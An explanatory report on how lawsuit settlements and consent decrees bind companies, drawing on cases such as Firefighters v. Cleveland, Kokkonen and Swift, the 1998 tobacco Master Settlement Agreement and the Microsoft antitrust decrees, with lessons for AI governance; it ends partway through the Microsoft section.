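# Litigation settlements and consent decrees as unplanned instruments of AI governance

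## What makes a settlement or consent decree binding?

Few civil lawsuits in the United States reach a verdict, and many end in a settlement. A settlement agreement is a contract that ends or avoids a lawsuit. One side gives up its claim in return for something from the other, and the parties enforce the agreement like any other contract. A consent decree, also known as a consent judgment, is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment, so anyone who breaks it disobeys the court.

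AI governance is the rules and institutions that steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures and regulators usually create them. People who sue AI companies mostly have other aims, such as recovering money, stopping a rival or punishing a deception, but the settlements and consent decrees that end their suits can also determine how a company is structured and which safety duties it owes. Whether those terms are binding depends on law that judges developed in much older cases involving firefighters, meatpackers, a jail and an insurance agency.

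### From complaint to decree

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), also cited as *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland*, began in October 1980, when the Vanguards of Cleveland, an organisation of Black and Hispanic firefighters, filed a complaint against the city. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit and states what the defendant is accused of doing and which laws it is accused of breaking. The Vanguards alleged that the city discriminated in hiring, in assignments and above all in promotions. They said that the written examination was unfair, that seniority points made it worse, and that officials timed retirements so that minority candidates would not be near the top of the list when a post fell vacant.

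Discovery usually comes next, when each side must hand over documents and testimony. It is slow and expensive, and it can expose facts a defendant would rather keep private, so it gives the parties a reason to discuss settlement. Cleveland had less to learn from discovery than most defendants, because Black police officers had sued the city in 1972 and by 1980 it had lost on many of the same basic facts in other cases. By late December 1980, the city and the Vanguards were negotiating.

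The first decree that the city and the Vanguards proposed, in November 1981, would have lasted nine years and reserved 16 of 40 planned promotions to lieutenant for minority firefighters. Local 93, the union that represented most of the city's firefighters, had meanwhile joined the case as an intervenor, an outsider whom the judge lets in because the outcome may affect it. Judge Thomas Lambros said he was "appalled" that nobody had invited the union to the talks. He declined to rule on the proposal and told the city and the Vanguards to hear the union out. At a second hearing, witnesses testified that the department could promote 66 lieutenants rather than 40. Lambros then suggested a scheme like one that had settled a similar case in Atlanta, with more promotions for everybody over a shorter time. Forty hours of supervised bargaining produced a new text, which the union's members rejected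 by 660 votes to 89. The city and the Vanguards went ahead with a close copy, and Lambros approved it in January 1983.

The final decree had most of the usual terms. It had a sunset, or expiration date, four years away. The city had to send progress reports to the Vanguards and the union, and the judge kept jurisdiction, the power to enforce or amend the decree later. If a plaintiff doesn't trust the defendant's own reports, the parties can add a monitor, an outside person or committee who checks that the defendant obeys. In exchange, a plaintiff normally signs a release, a promise not to pursue the settled claims again, which is the main thing the defendant gets from settling. A judge can enforce the decree by punishing contempt, which is disobedience of a court order, with fines or other sanctions.

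### The other ways a dispute can end

Cleveland and the Vanguards could have signed a private contract and dropped the case. The Supreme Court's opinion lists several reasons why parties often prefer a decree. Such settlements take years to carry out and need someone to interpret them. A plaintiff who enforces a decree has fewer facts to prove than one who sues on a contract. Continuing jurisdiction also gives the court more ways to enforce the settlement and lets one court handle later disputes.

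Some agencies can bind a company without a judge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and antitrust law, issues its own consent orders with the company's agreement. *The Consent Decree Approval Process* (Collins, 2026) explains that these orders differ from Justice Department decrees in how they are enforced. A Justice Department decree is a federal injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, so a company that breaches it is immediately in contempt. When a company breaks an FTC order, the agency must first go to federal court to seek civil penalties or an injunction, and contempt becomes possible only if the company disobeys that injunction.

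A regulator may also accept a signed agreement that isn't backed by an order. One example is the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, on 27 October 2025.

The remaining option is to litigate to judgment, in which case neither side controls the terms. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that the Justice Department won its monopoly case over Google's advertising technology, but the judge refused to break up the business and ordered rules of conduct instead. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result substantial relief, citing an order that Google integrate its products closely with those of rivals.

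| Ending | Who must approve | Who can enforce | Penalty for breach | Are the terms public? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement agreement | The parties, and a judge too in class actions | The parties, usually in state court | Damages or an order to perform | Often not | When both sides have performed, or on an agreed date |
| Consent decree | The parties and a judge | The parties, in the court that entered it | Contempt | Yes | At its sunset, or when the court ends it |
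| FTC consent order | The company and the commissioners, with a 30-day comment period | The FTC, through federal court | Civil penalties; contempt if the company then disobeys an injunction | Yes | On its stated date, or when the FTC reopens it |
| Out-of-court agreement with a regulator | The company and the regulator | The regulator, as a party to the agreement | Contract remedies, or a lawsuit on the original claim if the regulator did not release it | Only if someone publishes it or a records law requires it | On an agreed date, or by renegotiation |
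| Litigated judgment | The judge, subject to appeal | The winning side, through the court | Contempt, where the judgment is an injunction | Yes | On its stated date, by later modification or by reversal |

One lawsuit can end in both a settlement and a verdict. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the concert company Live Nation together, and the department settled mid-trial on terms that let the company keep its subsidiary Ticketmaster. State attorneys general continued the case and won before the jury. According to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, the department argues that its deal would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could obtain from their verdict. That may be right, but it is also the standard argument for any settlement. The states' victory shows that settling with one plaintiff does not end the other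 plaintiffs' claims.

### What the parties may agree to

Local 93 appealed. It argued mainly that Title VII, the federal statute against job discrimination, barred any "order of the court" that required an employer to promote people it had passed over for reasons other than discrimination. Because a consent decree is a court order, it reasoned, the judge could not approve by consent what the statute forbade him to impose after a trial.

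In 1986, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court treated a consent decree as part contract and part judgment, and held that the duties in it come from the parties' agreement, not from the statute behind the complaint. Since then, federal courts have therefore been able to enter decrees that grant more than they could have ordered after a trial.

The Court limited that freedom. The decree must arise from a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction and help resolve it. Its terms must fall within the general scope of the plaintiff's pleaded case and further the aims of the law behind the suit. The parties cannot agree to do something illegal, and they cannot impose duties on people who have not consented or settle those people's claims. An intervenor such as Local 93 may present evidence and objections but cannot veto the decree, and only the parties to the decree risk contempt.

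Three justices dissented. Justice White thought it "wholly untenable" for a court to enter a decree requiring conduct that would violate Title VII, and he complained that the majority had barely examined whether this decree did. Justice O'Connor, who joined the majority, stressed that the decision was narrow: white firefighters could still challenge the promotions under other parts of the statute or under the Constitution. The rule gives courts broad power to enter consent decrees but leaves open whether the terms are lawful.

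A plaintiff with a modest claim may get more from a settlement than from a trial. If a state could prove only that a company had misled its customers, a trial might result in a fine and an order to stop misleading people. In a settlement, the same state might obtain an outside auditor or a safety committee, provided the company preferred that to a trial and the promise had some connection to the deception.

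### Who can enforce it after the case is closed

A judge who dismisses a case after the parties settle may have no power to enforce the settlement, though parties often assume otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Insurance Company of America* (1994) is an example. An insurance agent sued after the company ended his agency agreement. Near the end of the trial, the two sides settled orally and recited the substance of the deal to the judge in his chambers. The written dismissal order did not mention the settlement. Within weeks the two sides were arguing over whether the agent had to return certain files, and the company asked the judge to enforce the deal. He did so, citing an "inherent power".

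The Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge had no power to enforce the settlement. Federal courts have only the authority that the Constitution and statutes give them, and breaking a settlement is a breach of contract, which belongs in state court unless there is a separate basis for federal jurisdiction. The judge's knowledge and approval of the terms did not give the court jurisdiction. If the parties want a federal court to enforce their settlement, they must have the dismissal order include its terms or state that the court retains jurisdiction over it, so that breaching the settlement also violates the order.

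A settlement can fail this rule solely because the judge signed it too late. In *Hendrickson v. United States*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, applied the rule to a settlement that the federal government had signed in 1985. The trial judge had signed the agreement itself, but more than three weeks after he dismissed the case. The appeals court held that this was too late, so the plaintiffs lost an enforcement order they had won in 2014.

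The contract remains in force in such cases, but enforcing it is slower because the injured side has to start a new lawsuit and prove both the agreement and the breach. That side also has to do without the threat of contempt.

### When a decree can change

When a consent decree governs conduct for years, conditions will arise that nobody foresaw. The founding case on this problem is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932). In February 1920 the federal government sued the five leading American meatpackers under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. It accused them of monopolising meat and of moving into other foods by cutting prices just long enough to ruin smaller dealers. The packers denied the accusations but signed a decree the same month. Among other things, it barred them indefinitely from dealing in 114 food products, mostly fish, vegetables, fruit and groceries.

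The meatpackers spent the next decade trying to get out of the decree. A fruit-canning cooperative that sold to one of them persuaded a court to suspend it from 1925 to 1929. In 1930 Swift and Armour, the two largest packers, argued that the grocery trade had changed radically, and a lower court agreed to let them sell groceries wholesale. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Cardozo wrote that a court can always adapt an injunction aimed at future conduct, whether or not the parties consented to it. But he set a very high standard for doing so, "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions", and found that the packers had not met it. They were still enormous and could still undersell small grocers, which were the original reasons for the ban. Justice Butler, dissenting, noted that the government now conceded the packers were competing with one another, their profits were thin, and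 shops everywhere had begun to sell meat and groceries together. These facts were hard to dispute, but they did not help companies that had agreed to give up the grocery business "with their eyes open", as Cardozo put it.

Sixty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier to modify decrees that reform public institutions. Inmates had sued in 1971 over a Boston jail built in 1848, and a 1979 decree promised a new jail with a single cell for each detainee. Planners sized it for an inmate population they expected to fall, but the population rose. In 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells, and the lower courts refused, citing *Swift*. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that the words "grievous wrong" were never meant to have "a talismanic quality" that would prevent almost every change. Under its more flexible test, the party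 that wants a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that its proposal is suitably tailored to the change. Inconvenience is not enough, and a party that foresaw the problem but signed anyway carries a heavy burden.

Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found that lower courts disagreed about how far the flexible *Rufo* standard extended beyond public institutions. The choice of test for private companies would matter to an AI developer whose products change several times a year. Under *Swift*, the developer might have to keep following terms written for a model it no longer sells, while under *Rufo* it could argue that almost any technical shift was a significant change.

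New legislation is a stronger ground for modifying a consent decree than new facts, so parties cannot rely on a decree to outlast the statute it was meant to serve. In one case, a railroad and its unions agreed to a decree that banned requiring employees to join a union (a "union shop"), because federal law prohibited it at the time. Congress later changed the law, and the unions asked the court to modify the decree. The trial judge refused, and the Supreme Court held in 1961 that he had abused his discretion.

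### Public comment on antitrust decrees

Most settlements need only the parties' consent, plus a judge's approval if they take the form of a decree. In 1974, Congress added requirements through the Tunney Act for consent decrees that settle the Justice Department's civil antitrust suits. The U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2011) requires the department to publish the proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, with a statement of its likely effect on competition and the alternatives the department considered. Anyone may comment, and the department must respond. The defendant must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the deal, except those that its lawyers in the case had alone with the Justice Department. Once these steps are complete, the judge must find that the decree is in the public interest before entering it.

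How closely judges should review a decree has been disputed ever since. According to *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012), the Act's text seemed to call for a fresh decision with no deference to the government, but courts declined to read it that way. In 2004, Congress changed the list of factors that judges "may" consider to one they "shall" consider, and rejected the idea that a judge need only ask whether a decree would make a "mockery of the judicial function".

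Practice seems to have changed less than the text of the Act. Collins describes outright rejections as extremely uncommon and the Act as more a means of transparency than a real hurdle. Most decrees attract no comments. In merger cases the department lets the companies close their deal once the judge has signed an interim order, often months before the final ruling, and one judge was displeased to learn this in 2018. In 2026 a California judge approved the department's settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, although state enforcers had raised concerns about political influence, according to Law360's *DOJ's HPE Merger Settlement Approved Over State Objections*. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, has since filed a comment on the standard of review that the judge in the Live Nation case should apply.

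For AI, the Act's narrow scope matters more than its mildness. It does not cover private settlements or agreements with state attorneys general. The FTC follows its own rules, which are modelled on the Act but have a comment period half as long and involve no judge.

### Unplanned instruments, and two tests for them

The Cleveland fire department's promotion policy took shape during litigation, without anyone setting out to design it. The figure of 66 lieutenants came from testimony at a hearing, a judge brought in the model from Atlanta, and the term was cut from nine years to four after the union objected. The Supreme Court, quoting one of its earlier decisions, said that a decree "cannot be said to have a purpose". The parties have purposes, usually opposed, and the text reflects as much of each as their bargaining power and skill could secure.

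Settlements and consent decrees are unplanned instruments of AI governance because their terms depend on which legal claims happen to be available. A legislature that wanted safer AI could start with the danger and ask which duties would reduce it. A plaintiff starts with an available claim, and the terms must stay within the scope of that case. A consumer-protection suit therefore tends to produce promises about what a company tells its users, while an official who supervises charities can bargain over who controls a nonprofit and its assets. Neither kind of claim was designed for the risks of advanced AI, so a settlement or decree addresses those risks only if someone successfully bargained for terms that do.

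Durability is the first of two tests for judging a negotiated obligation. An obligation is durable if it stays in force, and the company obeys it, until its stated end or until an equal or stronger rule replaces it. The grocery ban meets at least the first part of this test, since it survived a four-year suspension and a direct challenge in the Supreme Court. The agreement in *Kokkonen* was much less durable, because the dismissal order lacked a sentence that would have kept the federal court's power to enforce it. Durability also depends on whether anyone with the right to enforce an obligation still wants to, which drafting cannot guarantee.

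An obligation is legitimate to the extent that its makers had authority, the people it affects were heard, and someone accountable can review it. Cleveland's decree does well by these measures. An elected city government and the people it had wronged agreed to it, a judge listened to the union's objections even though the union could not stop the deal, and two higher courts reviewed the result. A lawsuit that both sides want does less well. Law360's *DOJ Settlements Perceived As Flouting Litigation Norms* describes a series of fast settlements between the Trump administration and friendly parties that changed policy, and legal experts' worry that federal courts were no longer confined to genuine disputes. The weakness of those settlements is that they were planned, so no party had a reason to object. An out-of-court agreement between a regulator and a company can have the same weakness even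 when the two are true opponents, because no judge has to hear from anyone else before it takes effect.

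## What did the 1998 tobacco settlement achieve?

In November 1998, the attorneys general of 46 states and the four largest cigarette manufacturers signed an agreement that changed how companies sold cigarettes nationwide. A bill with many of the same aims had failed in the Senate five months earlier. Few American settlements have functioned so much like a statute, so this one is a natural comparison for anyone who hopes that lawsuits will regulate AI.

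### From medical bills to a national bargain

For decades, smokers who sued cigarette companies lost, often because jurors thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. State lawyers avoided this problem by making the state the plaintiff, since it paid for poor smokers' treatment through Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. Mississippi sued first, in 1994, and most other states followed, relying largely on consumer-protection and antitrust law.

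The states' legal theory was shaky. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that the states still had to prove wrongful conduct, as smokers had, and that they claimed all Medicaid spending on smoking-related illness, which assumed that nobody would have smoked if the companies had done nothing wrong. Viscusi had also calculated that smoking saved public money overall, because smokers die before drawing much in pensions and nursing-home care. Mississippi told the court that giving the companies credit for such savings would be "utterly repugnant to a civilized society", before the companies had raised the point. No court resolved the matter, because no state's case reached a verdict.

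The companies first settled with the four states whose cases were furthest along. They promised Mississippi $3.6 billion, more than it had asked for, when its trial was about to begin. They promised $11.3 billion to Florida, $15.3 billion to Texas, and $6.6 billion to Minnesota, which settled partway through the first of the state trials.

Meanwhile the industry and a group of attorneys general negotiated a national deal, which they announced in June 1997. The companies would make annual payments, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* estimated at about 62 cents a pack, and would pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall to agreed targets. In return they wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages. Only Congress could grant that, since attorneys general cannot give up the claims of individual smokers.

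Senators raised the proposed cost and reduced the companies' protection from lawsuits. The main bill, S. 1415, was projected to cost $1.10 a pack, and some financial analysts put the figure above $2. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed in June 1998.

The attorneys general then settled for a weaker deal that did not need Congress. The *Master Settlement Agreement* of November 1998 did not restrict private lawsuits, gave no federal agency power over tobacco, and cost far less per pack than the Senate bill would have. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes it as a much watered-down version of the deal that the Senate had defeated. Even so, the companies agreed to pay the 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, on top of the $36.8 billion they owed the four states that had settled first.

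### What the companies agreed to

The settlement is a contract with a consent decree attached for each state. A court in each state entered that state's decree and kept exclusive jurisdiction over it. This avoids the problem in *Kokkonen*, where a federal enforcement order was overturned because the court had not kept jurisdiction over the settlement. A state can enforce the terms only within its borders, and private citizens cannot enforce them. A company that disobeys risks contempt, but its executives cannot be penalized personally.

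Most of the conduct terms concern marketing. The companies may not target anyone under 18 or use cartoons in advertising. They had 150 days to take down their billboards and their advertisements in stadiums, shopping malls, buses and stations. They may not pay to have cigarettes appear in films, sell clothing with brand names on it, or give out free samples anywhere that admits minors. They may put a brand name on one sponsored event a year, but not on a concert or a team sport. Magazine advertisements, small signs at shops and price discounts stayed legal.

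Other terms restricted how the industry lobbied and handled health research. The companies had to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body, and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had funded science for them. They promised not to misrepresent the health effects of smoking or agree among themselves to suppress research. They also gave up the right to oppose some kinds of state bills aimed at youth smoking, such as limits on vending machines, but could still oppose tobacco taxes.

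A legislature would have struggled to impose several of these terms, because the First Amendment protects both lobbying and commercial advertising. The companies waived any claim that the terms violated their constitutional rights. That waiver proved valuable in 2001, when the billboards stayed down even though the Supreme Court struck down most of Massachusetts's own limits on outdoor tobacco advertising.

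The settlement also paid for a new anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative. It received $25 million a year for ten years and was due $1.45 billion over five years for public education. Attorneys general, governors and state legislators choose six of its eleven directors, and those six choose the rest. The foundation may not lobby or "vilify" any person or company. Lorillard, one of the four manufacturers, sued, claiming that the foundation's advertisements vilified it, and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court in 2006. From 2004, the companies owed the foundation up to $300 million a year only if the signatories held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Their share fell below that, and the large payments stopped.

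Finally, the companies had to publish the internal documents that states had obtained in discovery. They put the documents on searchable websites and had to add more from new smoking cases until June 2010. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps an archive of more than 19 million industry documents, many of them from this and other settlements. Discovery usually helps only the side that paid for it, but Viscusi and Hersch note that publishing these documents made them a public good and made later lawsuits cheaper to bring.

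### How the payments rise and fall

The settlement in effect gave the states a tax on cigarettes. The base amount of the companies' main annual payment rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2018 and stays there indefinitely. Each company pays according to its share of the four companies' sales. An inflation adjustment raises the total by at least 3% a year, but if the four companies ship 10% fewer cigarettes than in 1997, the payment drops by 9.8%.

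A tobacco manufacturer that had not signed the settlement could undercut those that had, because it avoided the costs of complying. An agreement that bound only some AI developers would likewise give the others an advantage. The tobacco negotiators addressed this problem in two ways.

First, they drafted a model law for the states to pass. It requires a manufacturer that stays out of the settlement to pay a fixed sum per cigarette into an escrow account, as a reserve against future lawsuits. Since 2007 the sum has been about 38 cents a pack before inflation adjustments. The manufacturer keeps the interest, and it gets the deposit back after 25 years if no state has won a claim against it.

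Second, they gave the states a reason to pass and enforce that law. The non-participating manufacturer adjustment can reduce the states' payments when the signatories lose market share to outsiders, but only if independent economists find that the settlement's costs were a significant cause of the loss. The formula ignores the first two percentage points of lost share and takes 3% off the payment for each further point, up to a threshold where a different rate applies.

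Suppose the base payment is $9 billion, the four companies' sales have fallen 40% since 1997, and the signatories' market share has dropped from 99% to 92%. The calculation below leaves out inflation and the other adjustments.

| Step | Calculation | Left for the states |
|---|---|---|
| Base payment | | $9.00 billion |
| Lower sales | 40% × 0.98 = 39.2% off | $5.47 billion |
| Lost market share | 99 − 2 − 92 = 5 points; 5 × 3% = 15% off | $4.65 billion |

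A state entitled to 2% of the money would have received about $109 million before the final 15% cut and about $93 million after it. A state that "diligently enforced" its escrow law keeps the full $109 million, and the other states absorb its part of the cut. If the diligent states account for half the money, the rest lose 30% instead of 15%. A state with a 2% share that did not diligently enforce its law would then receive $77 million, and in a bad year it could lose its whole payment.

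No legislature wanted to take that risk. More than half the states had passed the law by April 2000, and the rest followed. The original version let a company reclaim any part of its deposit above that state's share of what the company would have owed nationwide. A manufacturer that sold only in a state with a 2% share could therefore recover nearly all of its deposit. Legislatures later amended their laws to stop this.

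### What happened to prices and smoking

Smokers paid for the settlement through higher cigarette prices. Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, report that the companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after signing. Sloan and Trogdon, in *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, found that average prices rose by 73 cents in 2002 dollars, while the settlement cost the companies an estimated 62 cents. They attribute the increase to payments that rise with sales and to a market of four large firms, which can pass on more than the full amount of a tax.

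Sloan and Trogdon also tested whether legislatures treated the settlement as a substitute for cigarette taxes. They compared state taxes before and after the settlement, from 1990 to 2002, allowing for differences in politics and smoking rates. Cigarette taxes ended up about 10 cents a pack higher than they would otherwise have been. Beer taxes, which served as a comparison because brewers had faced no such suits, did not rise similarly. The lawsuits seem to have weakened the industry's influence on state legislatures as well as its position in court.

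It is much harder to say how much the settlement reduced smoking, because it took effect in every state at once, leaving none for comparison. Cutler and colleagues, who had been expert witnesses for Massachusetts, forecast that it would eventually cut smoking by 11% to 13%, mostly through higher prices and partly through anti-smoking advertising. They would have predicted a fall of about 8% from the price rise alone, but sales fell about 6.5% in 1999.

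They assumed that the marketing bans would have no effect. Billboards and transit advertisements had made up only 6.3% of the industry's marketing budget in 1996, and companies could move the money elsewhere. Even a favourable reading of earlier research implied that a 10% cut in advertising would reduce smoking by only 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for total sales but weaker for teenagers, whom the bans were meant to protect and who may respond to cartoon advertisements differently from middle-aged smokers.

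Teenage smoking fell steeply. In the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month rose from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997, then fell to 21.9% in 2003 and 3.8% in 2021. But the peak came the year before the settlement, and *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that other tobacco policies arrived at about the same time. The Congressional Research Service had warned that higher prices might deter teenagers less than people thought.

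The best evidence for the effect of a specific part of the settlement concerns the foundation's advertising. In a 2005 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues used surveys of about 50,000 students a year to compare areas with more and less exposure to the foundation's "truth" campaign. Smoking among these students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of the decline to the campaign. So the settlement probably contributed to the fall in youth smoking by raising prices and funding the advertising. The marketing bans may have helped too, but nobody has convincingly isolated their effect.

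The bans clearly changed where the industry spent its money. Viscusi and Hersch analyzed Federal Trade Commission figures for 1975 to 2005, adjusting for the existing trend in each category. Spending on billboards, transit advertisements, shop displays and branded items fell after the settlement. Total marketing spending rose about $6 billion a year above trend, nearly all of it in discounts. In 2005 dollars, price discounts and promotional payments to retailers grew from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005. With coupons and free packs included, price cuts made up 93% of marketing spending in 2005, up from 76% in 1998.

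Viscusi and Hersch rightly object to reading these figures as a surge in advertising, since a discount lowers the price and does little to glamorise a brand. But higher prices were the settlement's most effective means of reducing smoking, and the companies were spending billions to lower them for the customers most likely to quit or switch brands.

### Where the money went

The states had sued over the cost of treating smokers, and the agreement's preamble mentions reducing youth smoking. But the agreement did not require the states to spend the money on either purpose. The only promise about how the money would be used came from the companies, which agreed not to support diverting it to uses unrelated to tobacco or health.

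State legislatures themselves diverted the settlement money. Between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, the 46 states received $52.6 billion, including money borrowed against future payments. Only 3.5% went to tobacco control, and because that category is broad, the figure overstates what states spent on preventing smoking. Almost a third went to health programmes of all kinds, and most of the rest covered budget deficits and general spending. Tennessee put all its money into general revenue, and Kentucky set aside half for economic assistance to tobacco farmers.

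In 2000, only Mississippi, which was not part of the national agreement, met the spending levels that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended for tobacco prevention. A study cited by Viscusi and Hersch found that in 2001 states with more smokers spent less per person on tobacco control. If the attorneys general wanted the money to reduce smoking, they needed to write that into the agreement while they still had bargaining power.

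### How well it has lasted

Tobacco companies still make the settlement payments each year, and about 40 more companies have joined the agreement since 1998, according to Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*. The agreement also bars signatories from selling a cigarette brand for the American market to any company that will not take on the same obligations. That clause matters in an industry that has consolidated since the settlement, with Reynolds absorbing both Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

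The payment amounts have been less reliable than the duty to pay. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, which covers payments through 2016, found that falling sales had reduced the payments by more than inflation had raised them. The market-share adjustment has caused the longest fight. The companies claimed it for 2003 and withheld money, and the parties argued for a decade over which states had "diligently enforced" their escrow laws, a vague standard on which billions of dollars depended. In 2013 an arbitration panel ruled on 15 states and found that six had not met it. Many other states had already compromised with the companies, and disputes over later years continued.

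Companies complied less consistently with the marketing limits. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for magazine advertising that broke the ban on targeting young people. An appeals court upheld the finding of a violation but told the judge to reconsider the amount, and the company eventually paid $17.25 million. The bans are permanent, but the states' special right under the settlement to inspect company records and interview staff when they suspected a violation lasted only seven years.

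Enforcement could not extend the settlement to new products that fell outside its definitions. The agreement defines a cigarette as a product containing nicotine and tobacco that the user burns or heats. A liquid-nicotine e-cigarette contains no tobacco leaf, so its maker owed nothing under the 1998 terms. When the e-cigarette company Juul became popular with teenagers, the states had to open new investigations and file new lawsuits, which led to settlements in 2022 and 2023. AI products change much faster than cigarettes, so the definitions in an AI agreement may matter more than how long the agreement lasts.

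### Who had a say

The settlement's legitimacy is harder to defend. No state legislature ratified it, although it worked like a tax and set national advertising rules. It did have the approval of a court in every state, and most attorneys general are elected. Viscusi and Hersch criticise it mainly for skipping the votes and public rulemaking that such measures normally need, an objection that applies to lawmaking by lawsuit in general. Legislatures did vote on the escrow laws, but their states risked losing payments if they refused.

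Bargaining power also affected how the states divided the money. Viscusi and Hersch compared each state's share with its share of smoking-related medical costs. Washington, whose attorney general led the negotiations, received 40% more than its costs would justify. New York accounted for 15% of the costs and received 13% of the money. Alabama, whose attorney general's office had declined to sue because it thought the legal theories were weak, still received slightly more than its share of the costs.

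New manufacturers had the strongest grounds for complaint, because they had deceived nobody and taken no part in the negotiations, yet had to join the settlement or pay into escrow. Small companies and their distributors therefore brought most of the court challenges.

One challenge relied on the Compact Clause of the Constitution, which says that states may not make agreements with one another without Congress's consent. Read literally, the clause would have invalidated the settlement, but the Supreme Court applies it only to agreements that increase state power at the federal government's expense. In 2002 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia rejected a suit by Star Scientific, a small manufacturer, because the settlement had strengthened the states against tobacco companies but not against Congress. Another appeals court agreed in 2010.

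The antitrust challenges came closer to succeeding. Cigarette wholesalers argued that the settlement created a cartel by punishing any signatory that cut prices to win customers. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation. But it ruled for the companies because antitrust law does not cover what businesses obtain by petitioning the government, and the court counted negotiating a settlement with the states as petitioning. An appeals court in New York let cigarette importers pursue a similar case in 2004, but they lost at trial and again on appeal in 2010. Viscusi and Hersch found no evident increase in the industry's concentration, so the harm to competition may have been smaller than the plaintiffs feared.

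A more lasting concern is that the states sold bonds backed by future settlement payments, raising $16 billion by 2005. Washington's Tobacco Settlement Authority, for example, bought 29.2% of the state's payments from July 2003 onwards and borrowed against them. Bondholders are repaid only if people keep buying cigarettes and the manufacturers stay solvent.

An Illinois class action showed how this could affect a state's interests. In 2003 a judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers of "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. Tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value, California cancelled a planned sale, and New York completed its own only by promising to cover any shortfall from general revenue. Attorneys general from other states then urged the Illinois courts to lower the appeal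 bond. They had sued the industry for deceiving smokers, but they now had a sound budgetary reason to seek leniency for it.

### The federal verdict and the 2009 statute

In 1999 the federal government sued the major manufacturers under the racketeering statute, a law written mainly against organised crime, and refused to settle. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. The states' settlement contains no such public finding and no admission of wrongdoing. Kessler also found that the companies had begun to evade the 1998 agreement, and at times to break it, almost as soon as they signed it.

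Kessler's remedies were modest by comparison. An appeals court had already ruled that the statute did not let the government seize the companies' past profits, of which it had sought $280 billion. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking. The companies fought over the wording for years, and the statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017. Signs went up in shops only in 2023. By contrast, the states' settlement required the companies to take down their billboards within five months.

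In 2009, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such authority. Viscusi and Hersch trace the law back to the failed national deal of 1997, which suggests that the lawsuits eventually helped bring about legislation. The companies must follow both the statute and the settlement, because they had agreed to keep complying with the settlement after any later law unless doing so would be illegal.

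The settlement and the Act differ most in which companies they can bind. The Act covers every manufacturer, whether or not it signed the 1998 settlement, and lets the FDA extend its rules to new tobacco products. The agency did so for e-cigarettes in 2016, without needing their makers' consent.

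## What did the Microsoft decree change, and what did it leave alone?

Two consent decrees, negotiated in 1994 and 2001, limited how Microsoft could license Windows, the operating system on most of the world's personal computers. Unlike the cigarette makers, Microsoft kept redesigning its main product while under court order, so its cases are a better guide to how well a decree's fixed wording applies to software that keeps changing.

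### The first decree and the word "integrated"

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Microsoft in 1990 and twice split evenly over whether to act. The Justice Department took over in 1993 and in July 1994 filed a complaint together with a decree Microsoft had already accepted. The decree mainly targeted the "per-processor" licence, under which a computer maker paid Microsoft for every machine it shipped with a given type of processor, whether or not the machine ran Microsoft's software. A maker that installed a rival operating system therefore paid twice. The decree banned these licences for six and a half years.

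Judge Stanley Sporkin, who had to review the decree under the Tunney Act, refused to approve it in February 1995. He had read a book about Microsoft and wanted to know why the government had not pursued other practices it described, such as announcing products long before they were ready to keep customers from buying a competitor's. He also thought the decree did nothing about the market position Microsoft had already gained.

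The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed him four months later and sent the case to another judge. It held that a judge may compare a decree with the complaint the government filed but may not ask why the government did not file a broader one. A judge could still object if the decree's terms were ambiguous, its means of enforcement were inadequate or it would harm outsiders. Congress amended the Tunney Act in 2004 partly in response to this line of cases.

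One term of the decree was ambiguous, though it had played little part in the argument over approval. Microsoft could not make a computer maker license another product as a condition of getting Windows, but this rule did not stop Microsoft from "developing integrated products". The negotiators were thinking of Windows 95, which merged two older Microsoft products, MS-DOS and Windows. Microsoft then added a web browser, Internet Explorer, and required computer makers to ship it with Windows.

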